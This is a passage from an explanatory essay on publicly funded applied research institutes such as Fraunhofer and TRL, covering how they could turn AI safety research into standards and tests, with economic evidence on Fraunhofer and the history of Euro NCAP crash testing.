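# Publicly funded applied research institutes and AI safety

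## What applied research institutes do and where AI safety might need them

An applied research institute is a body with a public mission and some public funding that develops knowledge for firms and governments to use. Specialists often call it a research and technology organisation (RTO). Examples are Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, TNO in the Netherlands, VTT in Finland and South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Their engineers develop methods, test products, help to write technical standards and do research commissioned by clients. Larrue and Strauka (2022) collected data from 131 institutes for a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *The contribution of RTOs to socio-economic recovery, resilience and transitions*. In 2019–20 these institutes employed about 138,000 people and had a combined budget of 18.7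 billion euros.

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it ends with a published paper or stays inside the company that did the work. Applied institutes exist to turn research findings into tests and written rules that other people can use. Whether they could do this for AI is an open question, partly because governments have been building new institutes for that purpose since 2023.

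### Universities, regulators, test houses and AI safety institutes

Universities teach, and their researchers mostly choose their own questions, whereas an applied institute has to plan its work around what customers need and around equipment that must pay for itself. Their sources of income reflect this difference. Arnold, Clark and Jávorka (2010), in *Impacts of European RTOs*, noted that the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, a technical university with several applied institutes on its campus, got only about 3% of its income from industry.

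Unlike a regulator, an applied research institute cannot order a company to do anything. It can advise or run tests for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

Private test houses look more like public institutes. TÜV SÜD, a German company, sells testing and certification, and its laboratories may have much the same instruments. But such a company has to recover its costs from customers, so it has little reason to spend years developing a test that nobody has yet asked to buy.

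An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best known. Arnold and colleagues distinguish applied institutes from government laboratories, which mainly supply services and information to the ministry that funds them. By that distinction, most AI safety institutes are government laboratories, because their main client is the state. An applied institute normally has many clients and wins most of its funding through competition.

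### The institutes founded since 2023

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024 and described safety evaluations as central to their work. These evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, especially where it might help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The early institutes also did research, worked on standards and liaised between governments and companies.

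That survey is now out of date. The institutes' international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). In November 2026, New York opened a state research centre to test the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, independently of their makers (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*).

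AI safety institutes are housed in very different kinds of organisation. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and the EU gave it to the AI Office, which is a regulator and so an exception to the usual definition. Germany is starting with a "virtual" institute that draws on its cybersecurity office and its network regulator. Korea placed its institute inside ETRI, an applied research institute.

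Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of these bodies, which began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of December 2025, announced a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, describes the network's coordinating function as "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. That seems a little too harsh, since members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guidance document, with the United States still listed as a member. Agreeing on how to test is a smaller step than testing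 together, but it is the part of the network's work that an applied institute could most readily use.

### Three channels from research to use

Applied institutes put research into use through standards, testing and contract research. A standard is an agreed written specification of how to make, measure or manage something. The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes how it works. ISO and the IEC are private organisations made up of national delegations with equal votes. A member proposes a standard, experts draft it, and the delegations comment and vote until they reach consensus. The subcommittee cannot set its own agenda because it acts on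 proposals its members have approved. Industry does much of the drafting. The standards are voluntary but can become binding once a law refers to them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act in this way.

The standards process suits bolts better than language models, because committees typically revise a standard only every five years. Most published standards are also paywalled, since sales help fund the standards organisations. When Fort wrote, work on AI standards had mainly covered terminology and, more recently, management processes, with much less on how to measure or test a model. An applied institute can contribute measurements and staff time to a standards committee, and it has no product of its own to protect. Fort makes a similar case for the AI safety institutes, which have technical staff and a government's standing.

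Testing is the second channel. Conformity assessment means checking by test, inspection or audit whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Where EU law requires an outside party to do this, a member state designates one, called a notified body. In accreditation, an oversight body examines the laboratory or certifier itself and recognises it as competent and impartial. Some applied institutes, such as Sweden's SP, started in measurement and testing and moved into research later.

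In contract research, a firm or ministry orders work and pays for it. Arnold and colleagues describe a typical sequence. The institute first explores a field and builds up a capability, then refines it in joint projects with industry, and finally sells it in more routine form through consulting, licences or spin-off companies. Clients seldom pay for the first stage.

### One test, from paper to requirement

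Suppose researchers want to test whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help. The test begins as a paper, for which a team at a university, a developer or an AI safety institute builds a practice network, has the model attack it and reports the success rate. That rate depends on choices the paper may barely mention, such as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and what counted as success.

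The next step is a written procedure that fixes those choices. Public measurement bodies and AI safety institutes have taken the lead on this. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's public measurement laboratory, reported that the American centre had released draft best practices for automated benchmark tests for public comment. It presented them as part of a wider effort to reach consensus in the network (NIST, 2026). The network's guidance followed in July and addresses outside evaluators directly. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define the aim of a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, and keep proper logs. It also covers elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, without which a laboratory can wrongly conclude that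 a model is harmless when the testing was poor.

A written procedure becomes a reproducible test when a second laboratory follows it and gets the same result, within a stated margin of uncertainty. This is ordinary practice in metrology, the science of measurement, but it is harder when the test is for dangerous capabilities. The Canadian institute, in a contribution to the network's discussions, favours openness about methods while withholding sensitive material, such as data on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological hazards. Publishing that material could help an attacker. It could also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. The second laboratory therefore needs access to material that must be kept secret. A public institute with secure premises and no model to sell could plausibly hold this material, though it would need staff who can keep up with models that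 change every few months.

The next step is accreditation. A national accreditation body examines a laboratory, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and the laboratory can then sell the test as a service whose quality a third party has checked. Test houses and applied institutes routinely sell accredited tests for other products. For AI, the network's guidance is only advice, and an evaluator who follows it gains no formal recognition.

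The last step is to require the test, which a bank can do in a purchasing contract and a legislature can do by law. Recent federal measures in the United States have been requests. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In September six companies signed a White House accord, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The administration may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Companies would then write the procedure as well as decide whether to follow it.

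The least developed step is turning a procedure into a service that someone can order, which is also the step applied institutes have the most practice with. Their most natural starting point may be testing whole AI systems, with their data, tools and users, rather than frontier models on their own. Singapore's institute has written separately about this kind of testing. A hospital or manufacturer buying an AI product needs it, and such buyers resemble the clients that applied institutes already serve.

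### Why companies pay for too little of this

In a hypothetical example, a reliable test costs 12 million euros to develop, saves each of ten developers 2 million euros, and spares the public 30 million euros of harm. The total benefit is 50 million euros, so the test is worth developing, but no developer gains by paying for it alone. In general, a firm invests when its own benefit *b* exceeds the cost *C*, while society gains whenever *nb* + *h* exceeds *C*, where *n* is the number of firms that benefit and *h* is the harm avoided by everyone else. The ten developers could form an association to share the cost, and some applied institutes did begin as research associations of this kind. But each member is tempted to let the others pay, and the association has no reason to count the 30 million euros of harm that the public would avoid.

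Arnold and colleagues add that a private company that builds up unusual equipment or skills has every reason to keep them to itself. Engineering consultancies, the closest private equivalent to an applied institute, struggle to do any research because they compete on price and clients won't pay for capabilities a consultancy might have in five years. This is the case for base funding, which is public money for an institute's mission rather than a specific project. An institute that loses it, they argue, gradually turns into a technical consultancy. By their count, Britain had no institutes with base funding left after the privatisations of the 1980s.

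The argument needs some care with AI, because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are rich and do test their products. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as medical and financial settings, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, which surely matter but can't be the whole explanation, since the figure for the universities was just 6%. Lack of data is probably another cause, because the companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that outsiders would need. What's missing, then,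 is mainly research that others can share and check, and research on what happens after release.

How an applied institute is funded also affects what it does. Larrue and Strauka found that few institutes have the supposedly ideal mix of a third each from base funding, competitive project grants and paying clients. Base funding made up about 43% of the sample's total income, but roughly half of the institutes got less than a fifth of their income this way, because the largest ones receive most of it. According to Arnold and colleagues, institutes with 30 to 40% base funding, such as Fraunhofer, can do a good deal of applied research of their own, while Danish and Swedish institutes with 10 to 15% lean towards development and services.

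Project grants steer an institute's work towards the funding programme's current priorities. Managers told Larrue and Strauka that such grants were often too short and volatile to plan around, and that EU grants covered only part of the overheads, so an institute that wins one needs other income to cover the rest. Client income keeps the work useful to somebody, but it also keeps projects small and close to present needs. The average private commission in 2019–20 was worth 143,000 euros. Neither source is well suited to funding a capability test that no customer has yet requested and that needs rebuilding with each generation of models.

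There is decent evidence that applied institutes help the firms they work with. Larrue and Strauka report a TNO study in which firms that used its services had 14 to 17% higher value added the following year than similar firms that did not. But matching firms corrects only for differences recorded in the data, and the most capable firms may be the ones that seek out an institute. EARTO, the institutes' European trade association, paid for both Larrue and Strauka's study and that of Arnold and colleagues. A more important limitation for AI safety is that value added measures business success, and a product can sell better without being any safer.

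### Capture

An institute is captured when its judgement shifts towards the interests of those who pay, supply or direct it. The most obvious route is through paying clients. A laboratory that depends on fees from the firms whose products it tests may lose a customer each time it fails a product, because the firm can look for a more lenient laboratory. This pressure exists even if nobody offers a bribe. Accreditation and income from other sources are meant to counter it.

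For an AI institute, who provides access to models may matter more than who provides the money. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the British institute's access depends on cooperation, not legal obligation. Academics are in a weaker position still. Strauss and colleagues write that companies typically limit their academic partners' access tightly and require corporate approval before publication. In Germany, interest groups have argued for keeping the new institute clearly separate from the regulators so that developers will trust it. That is reasonable, but an institute that depends on a developer's trust also has a reason not to embarrass that developer. Leading companies have since promised outside evaluators access to their operations. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026),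 from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses how to make sure that the results are useful.

The third route is pressure from the sponsoring government, which also provides the base funding that is the standard protection against pressure from clients. A minister can achieve the same effect as altering a finding by changing an institute's mandate, its director or its right to publish. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said that the American centre had recently come under an informal duty to report to a White House office. The centre had already stopped publishing its research. Some people cited in the report feared that the White House would mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money.

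## Fraunhofer's contract research and its test catalogue for AI

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is the world's largest publicly funded organisation for applied research, with 75 institutes and research units and about 31,900 employees in 2023. Unusually, it has given economists access to its confidential contract records, so there is some evidence of what its clients gained from their contracts. One of its institutes has written a catalogue for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. The rules for funding Fraunhofer's work with manufacturers also affect how far it can pursue AI safety work.

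### Who pays for Fraunhofer

Fraunhofer began in Bavaria in 1949 and struggled for its first decade. Other researchers opposed it because their own funds were shrinking. According to Beise and Stahl (1998), in *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, Fraunhofer survived the late 1950s only because the Defence Ministry became its main client. In 1959 it had nine institutes and a budget worth less than €10 million in today's money. Grant, Figus and Schubert (2022), in *Understanding the macroeconomic Effects of public Research*, date its growth from 1973, when the German parliament accepted what became known as the Fraunhofer model.

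Under the model, an institute that earns more from industry also receives more base funding, which is public money it can spend as it likes. Suppose an institute gets a fixed amount plus, at a hypothetical rate, 30 cents of base funding for each euro it earns from firms. A €1 million contract then brings in €1.3 million, and the director can spend the additional €300,000 on research that nobody has ordered. If the client leaves, the institute loses all €1.3 million.

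This gives researchers a strong reason to find out what firms need. It also weakens the usual argument that base funding protects an institute from its clients, because here an institute that loses a client also loses some of its base funding.

According to the OECD, Fraunhofer's total budget reached €3.6 billion in 2025, 27% more than in 2020. The OECD's detailed breakdown is for 2023, when about €3 billion went through what Fraunhofer calls contract research. The term is confusing because it covers most of Fraunhofer's research, including the part that base funding pays for. Base funding supplied €824 million (27%), nine-tenths of it from the federal government and the rest from the states. Publicly funded projects supplied €1.3 billion (43%). Industry supplied €836 million (28%), made up of €679 million in research contracts and €157 million in licence fees. The €3 billion excludes defence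 research and large building and equipment projects.

Public projects now bring in about 50% more than either of Fraunhofer's other two funding sources, and they grew by 19% in 2022–23. The OECD's description of the three sources as roughly equal is therefore out of date. About 70% of the €3 billion comes from governments and other non-commercial funders, so a ministry that wants Fraunhofer to work on AI safety has more influence than any single company.

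Small and medium-sized firms make up about 65% of Fraunhofer's commercial clients, but large firms are much more likely to buy research directly. In 2018, 36% of German manufacturers with at least 500 employees had a research contract with Fraunhofer, against 4% of those with 20 to 49 employees. Small manufacturers more often worked with Fraunhofer through publicly funded joint projects, in which 10% of them took part. The OECD also reports interviews with 215 small and medium-sized firms, most of which wanted help developing products. They were less interested in help with standards, training and certification, which suggests that ordinary commercial demand may not pay for AI testing.

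### What clients gained from their contracts

The most detailed evidence comes from Comin, Licht and colleagues (2019), in *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?*. They matched Fraunhofer's records of contracts from 1997 to 2014 with the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, a European survey of firms' performance and new products. Fraunhofer started about 6,500 projects a year with private firms in this period, according to Foote (2019), in *Fact of the Week*, a note for an American think tank.

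The most capable firms may be the ones that hire Fraunhofer, so economists would usually look for an instrument, an outside event that pushed some firms towards Fraunhofer for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Comin and colleagues instead constructed an instrument from the data themselves, using a method that the econometrician Arthur Lewbel published in 2012. The method relies on heteroscedasticity, meaning that the unexplained variation in something is larger for some groups than for others.

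Let *F* be the part of a firm's Fraunhofer spending that its known characteristics, such as size and industry, do not predict. Let *G* be the unexplained part of its growth, and let *β* be the true effect of spending on growth. Within any group of firms,

Cov(*F*, *G*) = *β* × Var(*F*) + *c*

where *c* is the hidden link, for example through good management. One group alone cannot separate *β* from *c*. But if two groups have different variances and the same *c*, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

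*β* = (Cov₁ − Cov₂) / (Var₁ − Var₂)

In an invented example, unexplained spending has a variance of 1 among small firms and 3 among large firms. Its covariance with growth is 2 among small firms and 3 among large firms. The effect is then (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 0.5. A simple regression on the small firms would have given 2, which is four times the effect. Lewbel's estimator extends this calculation to many characteristics at once.

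The estimate is correct only if *c* is the same in both groups, which it may not be. For example, large firms might more often than small firms commission a lot of research before launching an important product, then grow quickly because of the product. If that raised the covariance among large firms from 3 to 3.5, the method would return 0.75 instead of 0.5. Statistical tests can catch some such failures, but they cannot prove the assumption, because nobody observes *c*. The method is a reasonable choice when no outside instrument exists, though it is much weaker than an experiment.

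Comin and colleagues found that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the gains added up to 18% in sales and 12% in productivity, close to what a firm would get if the first year's boost to growth barely faded. Because the records cover only 18 years, only the earliest contracts can be followed for a full 15 years, and the long-run estimate probably depends heavily on the statistical model.

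Firms that returned to Fraunhofer more often gained more, and projects that created new technology had a stronger effect than those that only helped a firm adopt existing technology. If the same holds for AI, an institute would contribute more by inventing new tests than by running an established checklist, even though the checklist is easier to sell.

A VoxEU column on the 2018 version of the study reported slightly different short-run effects, of 1.4 and 0.7 points. It also reported that the same 1% increase raised the share of clients' employees with a university-level education by 0.2 points and the share of their sales from new products by 0.7 points. So clients seem to have become better at using research, in addition to buying it.

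### What "one percent" could mean

Taken literally, the headline result is implausibly large. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a Fraunhofer contract of €100,000, spending 1% more on the contract means spending another €1,000. An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth would add €130,000 in sales, or €130 for each additional euro spent.

The VoxEU column by the same authors gives a much lower estimate, in which each euro spent at Fraunhofer is associated with €13.18 more turnover. The two results agree only for a firm that spends about a tenth of its turnover at Fraunhofer, and few firms spend that much on all their research.

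The numbers make more sense if the 1% is a percentage of the firm's turnover. The firm in the example would then spend an additional €100,000 and sell €130,000 more in the short run, a good but believable return. This reading is only an inference from the arithmetic. Both the abstract and the column describe a 1% increase in contracts or spending, so readers have repeated it that way. In Foote's headline, for example, 1% more contract research raises sales by 18%, which would be an implausibly high return.

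### From €0.68 billion to €2.2 billion

The VoxEU column also scales the result up to the German economy. It multiplies the €682 million that firms paid Fraunhofer in 2016 by 13.18 to get €8.99 billion of additional turnover. Value added, which is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it bought in, is about 24% of turnover in Germany. That gives €2.2 billion of value added, slightly more than Fraunhofer's total budget of about €2.1 billion and more than three times what the firms paid.

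The multiplication is right, but it counts every additional euro of a client's sales as a gain for Germany, and some of those sales will have come from German competitors. If *d* is the share taken from them, the net gain is €2.16 billion × (1 − *d*), using the unrounded figure. This exceeds what clients paid unless *d* is above 68%, so the claim that the contracts are worth more than their price is fairly robust, provided the 13.18 is roughly right. But the gain falls below Fraunhofer's total budget once *d* passes about 3%, and displacement that small would be surprising, so the claim that contracts pay for the whole organisation is weak.

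One smaller problem is that the €682 million may include licence fees, since it fits the OECD's later totals for all industry income better than the OECD's figure for contracts alone. Another is that the clients' additional workers and machines would have produced something elsewhere. But the comparison may also understate the benefit, because the sum leaves out anything gained from public projects and spin-off companies, while the budget it is compared with includes their cost.

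A year later, in 2019, Comin and colleagues estimated that doubling Fraunhofer's industry revenue, an increase of €0.68 billion, would raise productivity across the German economy by 0.55%. In an economy of a little over €3 trillion, that is about €17 billion a year, roughly eight times the column's estimate of the value added by the same amount of contract money. Other estimates, which cover the whole organisation, are even higher.

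| Source | What it counts | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| VoxEU | Industry contracts in 2016 | €2.2 billion of value added, about 0.07% of GDP |
| Comin and colleagues | A doubling of industry revenue | 0.55% higher productivity |
| Grant and colleagues | All of Fraunhofer | 1.6% of GDP |
| A study cited by the OECD | All of Fraunhofer, in the long run | 3.65% of GDP |

Grant and colleagues tried to account for displacement. They estimated how Fraunhofer spending affects output in German regions and fed the result into a model of the whole economy, in which firms compete for workers and customers. They note that Comin and colleagues had warned against relying too heavily on their own economy-wide figures, because a study of individual firms cannot capture such competition.

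Fraunhofer ISI's *Estimating the macroeconomic impacts of public research*, a post from the organisation's own institute for innovation research, says the later work found that each additional euro in Fraunhofer's budget adds €21 to GDP. The figure falls to €18 when researchers compare regions with similar economies, to allow for Fraunhofer's tendency to locate in prosperous places. Across all the checks, it ranges from €18 to €29. The post cautions against treating such figures as exact, but argues that they are a lower bound because benefits spill over into other regions. That argument overlooks the possibility that a region with a Fraunhofer institute grows partly by drawing economic activity away from its neighbours.

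Fraunhofer was involved in producing much of this evidence. The earlier version of the contract study (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2018) listed Torben Schubert at both Lund University and Fraunhofer ISI. Schubert also co-wrote the paper with Grant, which Fraunhofer ISI published. The OECD counts a University of Strathclyde evaluation, which found the same investment effect of about €15 billion, as independent and external. Fraunhofer's involvement does not make the results wrong, and someone inside the organisation was probably needed to get access to the records. But the records are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the analysis.

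### How many innovations depend on public research

Beise and Stahl surveyed about 2,300 German manufacturers, asking whether they had introduced any product or process between 1993 and 1995 that, without recent public research, they would have developed more than a year later or not at all. Just under 9% of the innovating firms said yes. Such products accounted for less than 5% of all new-product sales in 1995.

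In this survey, firms that had benefited from public research named universities most often as a type of source, with public laboratories close behind. Among individual institutes, they named Fraunhofer's most often and almost never named Germany's large national science laboratories. Beise and Stahl thought Fraunhofer's higher share of industry funding explained the difference.

The survey does not contradict the contract study, because Fraunhofer could help its clients a great deal even if most firms never become clients. The survey probably misses some indirect help, since a manager may not know that an engineer learned a technique at a public institute or that a supplier's component began there. It is still a useful check on the larger claims about GDP. People interpret this kind of number very differently, however, and ZEW's *Knowledge Transfer in Public Research Better than Believed*,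 a press release about a joint study with Fraunhofer ISI and the Ifo Institute, presented a share of one in ten innovating firms as good news.

*Industry-Science-Interaction in Innovation* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Rammer, 2024), a more recent study, is harder to reconcile with the contract results. It used the 2013 to 2020 rounds of the same German survey to compare changes in new-product sales between firms that worked with scientific institutions and similar firms that did not. It looked separately at joint research, contract research and consulting, licensing, and exchanges of people. Only government-subsidised joint research raised sales of new products.

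This conflicts with the finding by Comin and colleagues that Fraunhofer contracts raise the share of sales from new products. One possible explanation is that Carioli and colleagues grouped universities with all other public research institutions, and Fraunhofer may be better at contract work than the average university. A contract can also help a firm without leading to a new product, for instance by fixing a fault on a production line. Fraunhofer's internal evaluation, which the OECD summarises, differs from Carioli and colleagues on short-term returns. It found that these were typically lower for joint projects than for contracts, although small firms did disproportionately well from joint projects.

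Carioli and colleagues give a sensible explanation of why joint research might work better than contract research. Partners in a joint project can change direction as they learn, and can pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, whereas a contract has to settle the content of the work at the start. Being able to change direction matters for AI because a test ordered in January may be out of date by the summer. If this explanation is right, subsidised projects in which developers, users and an institute build a test together are more promising than waiting for somebody to order one.

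Beise and Stahl found that the most important factor in whether a firm benefited from public research was whether it did research of its own, and this applies to either arrangement. Distance from the institute made no difference. A carmaker with hundreds of safety engineers can therefore use a published method, while a hospital with no AI specialists probably needs someone to carry out the test for it.

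### How the AI Assessment Catalog works

Fraunhofer's main attempt to provide such a method was the AI Assessment Catalog, which its Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), near Bonn, published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia funded this early-stage work, which clients seldom pay for, as part of a wider effort to develop certification for AI. The federal cybersecurity office was a partner in that effort.

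The catalogue is a guide to building and checking an AI application. It covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For example, a developer might build a system that reads job applications and recommends which candidates to interview. The developer would first describe what the system is for, who will use it, what data it learned from and how it fits into the rest of the hiring software.

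The next task is to rate how much protection people need in each area. A biased hiring tool can keep people from getting jobs, so fairness gets a high rating. Data protection does too, because applications contain many personal details. The tool cannot physically injure anyone. If the developer can justify a low rating for an area, the assessment does not have to examine it further.

For fairness, the developer then analyses what could go wrong, such as the system having learned from past decisions in which managers preferred men. The developer turns this risk into an objective, such as similar chances for equally qualified men and women, and then into a criterion that someone can check. In this example, the shares of men and women recommended for interview may differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The catalogue generally leaves such thresholds to the developer, who has to justify them,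 because a suitable limit for a hiring tool would make no sense for a machine that inspects welds.

The catalogue then calls for evidence in the form of documentation on the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the system's operation after release. For the recruitment system, this might include the make-up of the training data, test results for each group, a way for recruiters to overrule the system, and a plan for monitoring its recommendations. Suppose the first test uses 1,000 equally qualified candidates of each sex, and the system recommends 24% of the men and 18% of the women. The system fails, so the developer retrains it, and a second test gives 23% and 21%.

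The system now seems to pass, with a gap of 2 points, but the sample is too small to be sure. With 1,000 candidates in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, so the true gap could easily be above 3. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 13,000 candidates in each group.

Finally, the assessor judges whether the remaining risk in each area is acceptable, and then looks at conflicts between the areas. Checking for bias against women, for example, requires data on candidates' sex, which the developer might otherwise have deleted to protect the candidates' privacy. The overall verdict has to explain how the developer dealt with such conflicts and why the result is good enough.

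The catalogue is useful because it makes developers write down their whole argument, so an outsider can find the weak point. But two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system if one accepted a threshold of 3 points and the other accepted 5. The catalogue is therefore a procedure for constructing an argument rather than a reproducible test. To compare two hiring tools, a buyer would need someone to set the same threshold, sample and scoring for both.

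Fraunhofer IAIS and its partners tried out their approach in pilot assessments with companies. Pilots are a good way to find unclear instructions and requests for documents that companies cannot supply, but they are less informative about whether an assessment catches bad systems. Measuring that would require planting known faults in a set of systems, giving the systems to assessors who did not know where the faults were, and counting how many faults they missed.

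### From the catalogue to standards

The catalogue assumes that the developer knows what went into the system, which is often no longer true. Many companies now build on another company's foundation model, a large, general-purpose model trained on broad data. In 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS extended its approach to such systems in a white paper, *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. The assessor still starts from the particular application, then considers which weaknesses of the foundation model could affect it.

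For the hiring tool, that means asking whether its language model might invent a qualification or follow an instruction that a candidate has hidden in a CV. The company can test for both without seeing the training data. It is harder for the company to find out why the model behaves as it does, or whether next month's version will behave the same way, because it depends on the supplier for that information.

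Fraunhofer IAIS also contributed to the quality standard that MISSION KI published in November 2025. MISSION KI is a federally funded initiative led by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, and its partners included testing and auditing organisations. The standard is voluntary and mainly for AI systems that fall below the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. As in the catalogue, the requirements depend on how much protection an application needs.

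This is a sensible gap to fill, because the law requires much less of these systems and their buyers still want some assurance. But use of the standard is voluntary, so it cannot rely on demand from the AI Act as some services can. Developers will use it only if customers ask for the result or if the assessment is cheap enough to be worthwhile anyway. The small firms in the OECD's account have limited interest in standards and certification, which suggests that customer demand will be hard to find.

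ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, deals with AI in safety-related systems in road vehicles, such as software that recognises pedestrians. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before reaching the full consensus needed for an international standard. Fraunhofer took part in the work through its Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich.

The specification adds to safety rules that carmakers already know, including ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Manufacturers have to show why the AI component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle and update that argument as they collect data from the road. They already have engineers who can write such an argument and lawyers who know the consequences of not having one. An applied institute entering this field joins a system that already has customers, suppliers and regulators,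 whereas for hiring software it would have to help create such a system.

It is hard to say how widely companies use these documents. Anybody can download the AI Assessment Catalog for free and apply it without telling Fraunhofer. There is no public equivalent of the contract records that Comin and colleagues used, and sales would be the wrong thing to measure anyway. Better evidence would be how many systems developers changed or withdrew after an assessment, and whether systems that passed caused fewer problems than similar unassessed ones.

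The catalogue mostly does not apply to frontier models. A hospital or an employer could use it to check an application that runs on one, and some of the findings would be useful to the model's developer. But an assessment under the catalogue starts from the system's purpose, and a frontier model has no single purpose. Some of the most serious worries also concern a model's abilities rather than its defects. A model that helps a criminal break into a power company's network may be working reliably. AI safety institutes run capability tests to find out whether a model can help with such attacks. Germany is setting up its own such institute outside Fraunhofer.

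Fraunhofer has the engineers to develop such tests, and it could try them on models with freely downloadable weights without the developers' permission. But it has less financial reason to do so, because a capability test that no firm has ordered brings in no industry income and none of the base funding tied to that income. A public project, like the one that produced the catalogue, is a more likely source of money.

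## The Transport Research Laboratory and the Euro NCAP crash tests

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crashes new cars and gives each a rating of up to five stars. Much of the research behind its first tests came from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), which began in 1933 as the government's Road Research Laboratory. Cars are easier to test than AI systems, but this case, unlike Fraunhofer's catalogue, includes data on whether products that do well in the test go on to cause less harm.

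### Research before there was a customer

From the early 1970s, several European governments developed crash tests together through a committee of national laboratories, the European Experimental Vehicles Committee (EEVC). Britain did most of its work on side impacts between 1979 and 1990, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. The transport ministry spent about another £6 million on crash testing between 1992 and 1996, and no carmaker had ordered any of this work.

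European law at the time required only that the steering wheel not move too far back when a car with no dummy inside hit a solid wall head-on at about 50 km/h. In most real collisions, only part of each car's front strikes the other, so the impact reaches deeper into the structure and can crush the space where people sit. TRL ran 32 crash experiments on three popular models to find a laboratory test that reproduced this kind of impact. Its engineers chose the offset deformable barrier, a block faced with crushable honeycomb, which the car hits with only 40% of its front.

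*Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, by Ward, gives a detailed account of how the EEVC's crash tests became European law. The account is partisan, since Ward heads Global NCAP, which promotes crash ratings around the world. After lobbying by the carmakers' association, the European Commission proposed an easier frontal test in 1994 and put off the EEVC's version. It also lowered the barrier in the side test from 300 to 260 mm, where it would strike the stiff door sill, and conceded that no experiments supported that height. Adrian Hobbs of TRL gave evidence to the European Parliament alongside a Formula One driver, and in June 1996 the Parliament voted unanimously to restore the EEVC's tests. The tests became law for new models in October 1998.

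### The sale of the laboratory

The British government sold TRL during this period, a year before it sold the Building Research Establishment. Consultants had told ministers that a public-sector laboratory would adapt too slowly to its market and decline, according to Hansard (1994). The Transport Research Foundation, which included TRL's managers and does not distribute profits, bought the laboratory for about £6 million. It beat a consortium of engineering consultancies and motoring clubs, and completed the purchase on 31 March 1996. A union spokesman quoted in Commercial Motor's *Unions welcome in-house TRL sale* (1996) expected the arrangement to protect the laboratory's independence.

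The foundation still owns TRL, which now has about 320 employees. TRL has no shareholders to satisfy, but it has to earn its own income. The Engineer's *DIY enthusiasts*, an article about a new crash sled at TRL, notes that finance determines what the company invests in test facilities.

*Creating a market for safety* (2005), a booklet on Euro NCAP's first ten years, says that TRL suggested the rating programme and that the ministry took up the idea in 1995. When the sale went through, TRL was already testing seven small cars under a feasibility study for the ministry. The minister told Parliament that the study's report would name and compare the models only if the comparisons proved meaningful and fair.

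In November 1996 the Swedish road administration, the international motoring federation FIA and International Testing, which represented consumer groups, joined the British ministry as sponsors. The Dutch government, the European Commission and the German motoring club ADAC joined later. TRL and TNO, the Dutch applied research institute, crashed the cars, and a separate firm inspected them afterwards. The sponsors' technical working group decided the ratings. In 1999 control of the programme moved from Britain to a secretariat in Brussels.

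So TRL became a contractor to a programme it had invented. Privatisation did no obvious damage to the tests, but this is a weak argument for privatising laboratories, because the state had already paid for the slow work of developing them.

### From a crash to a star rating

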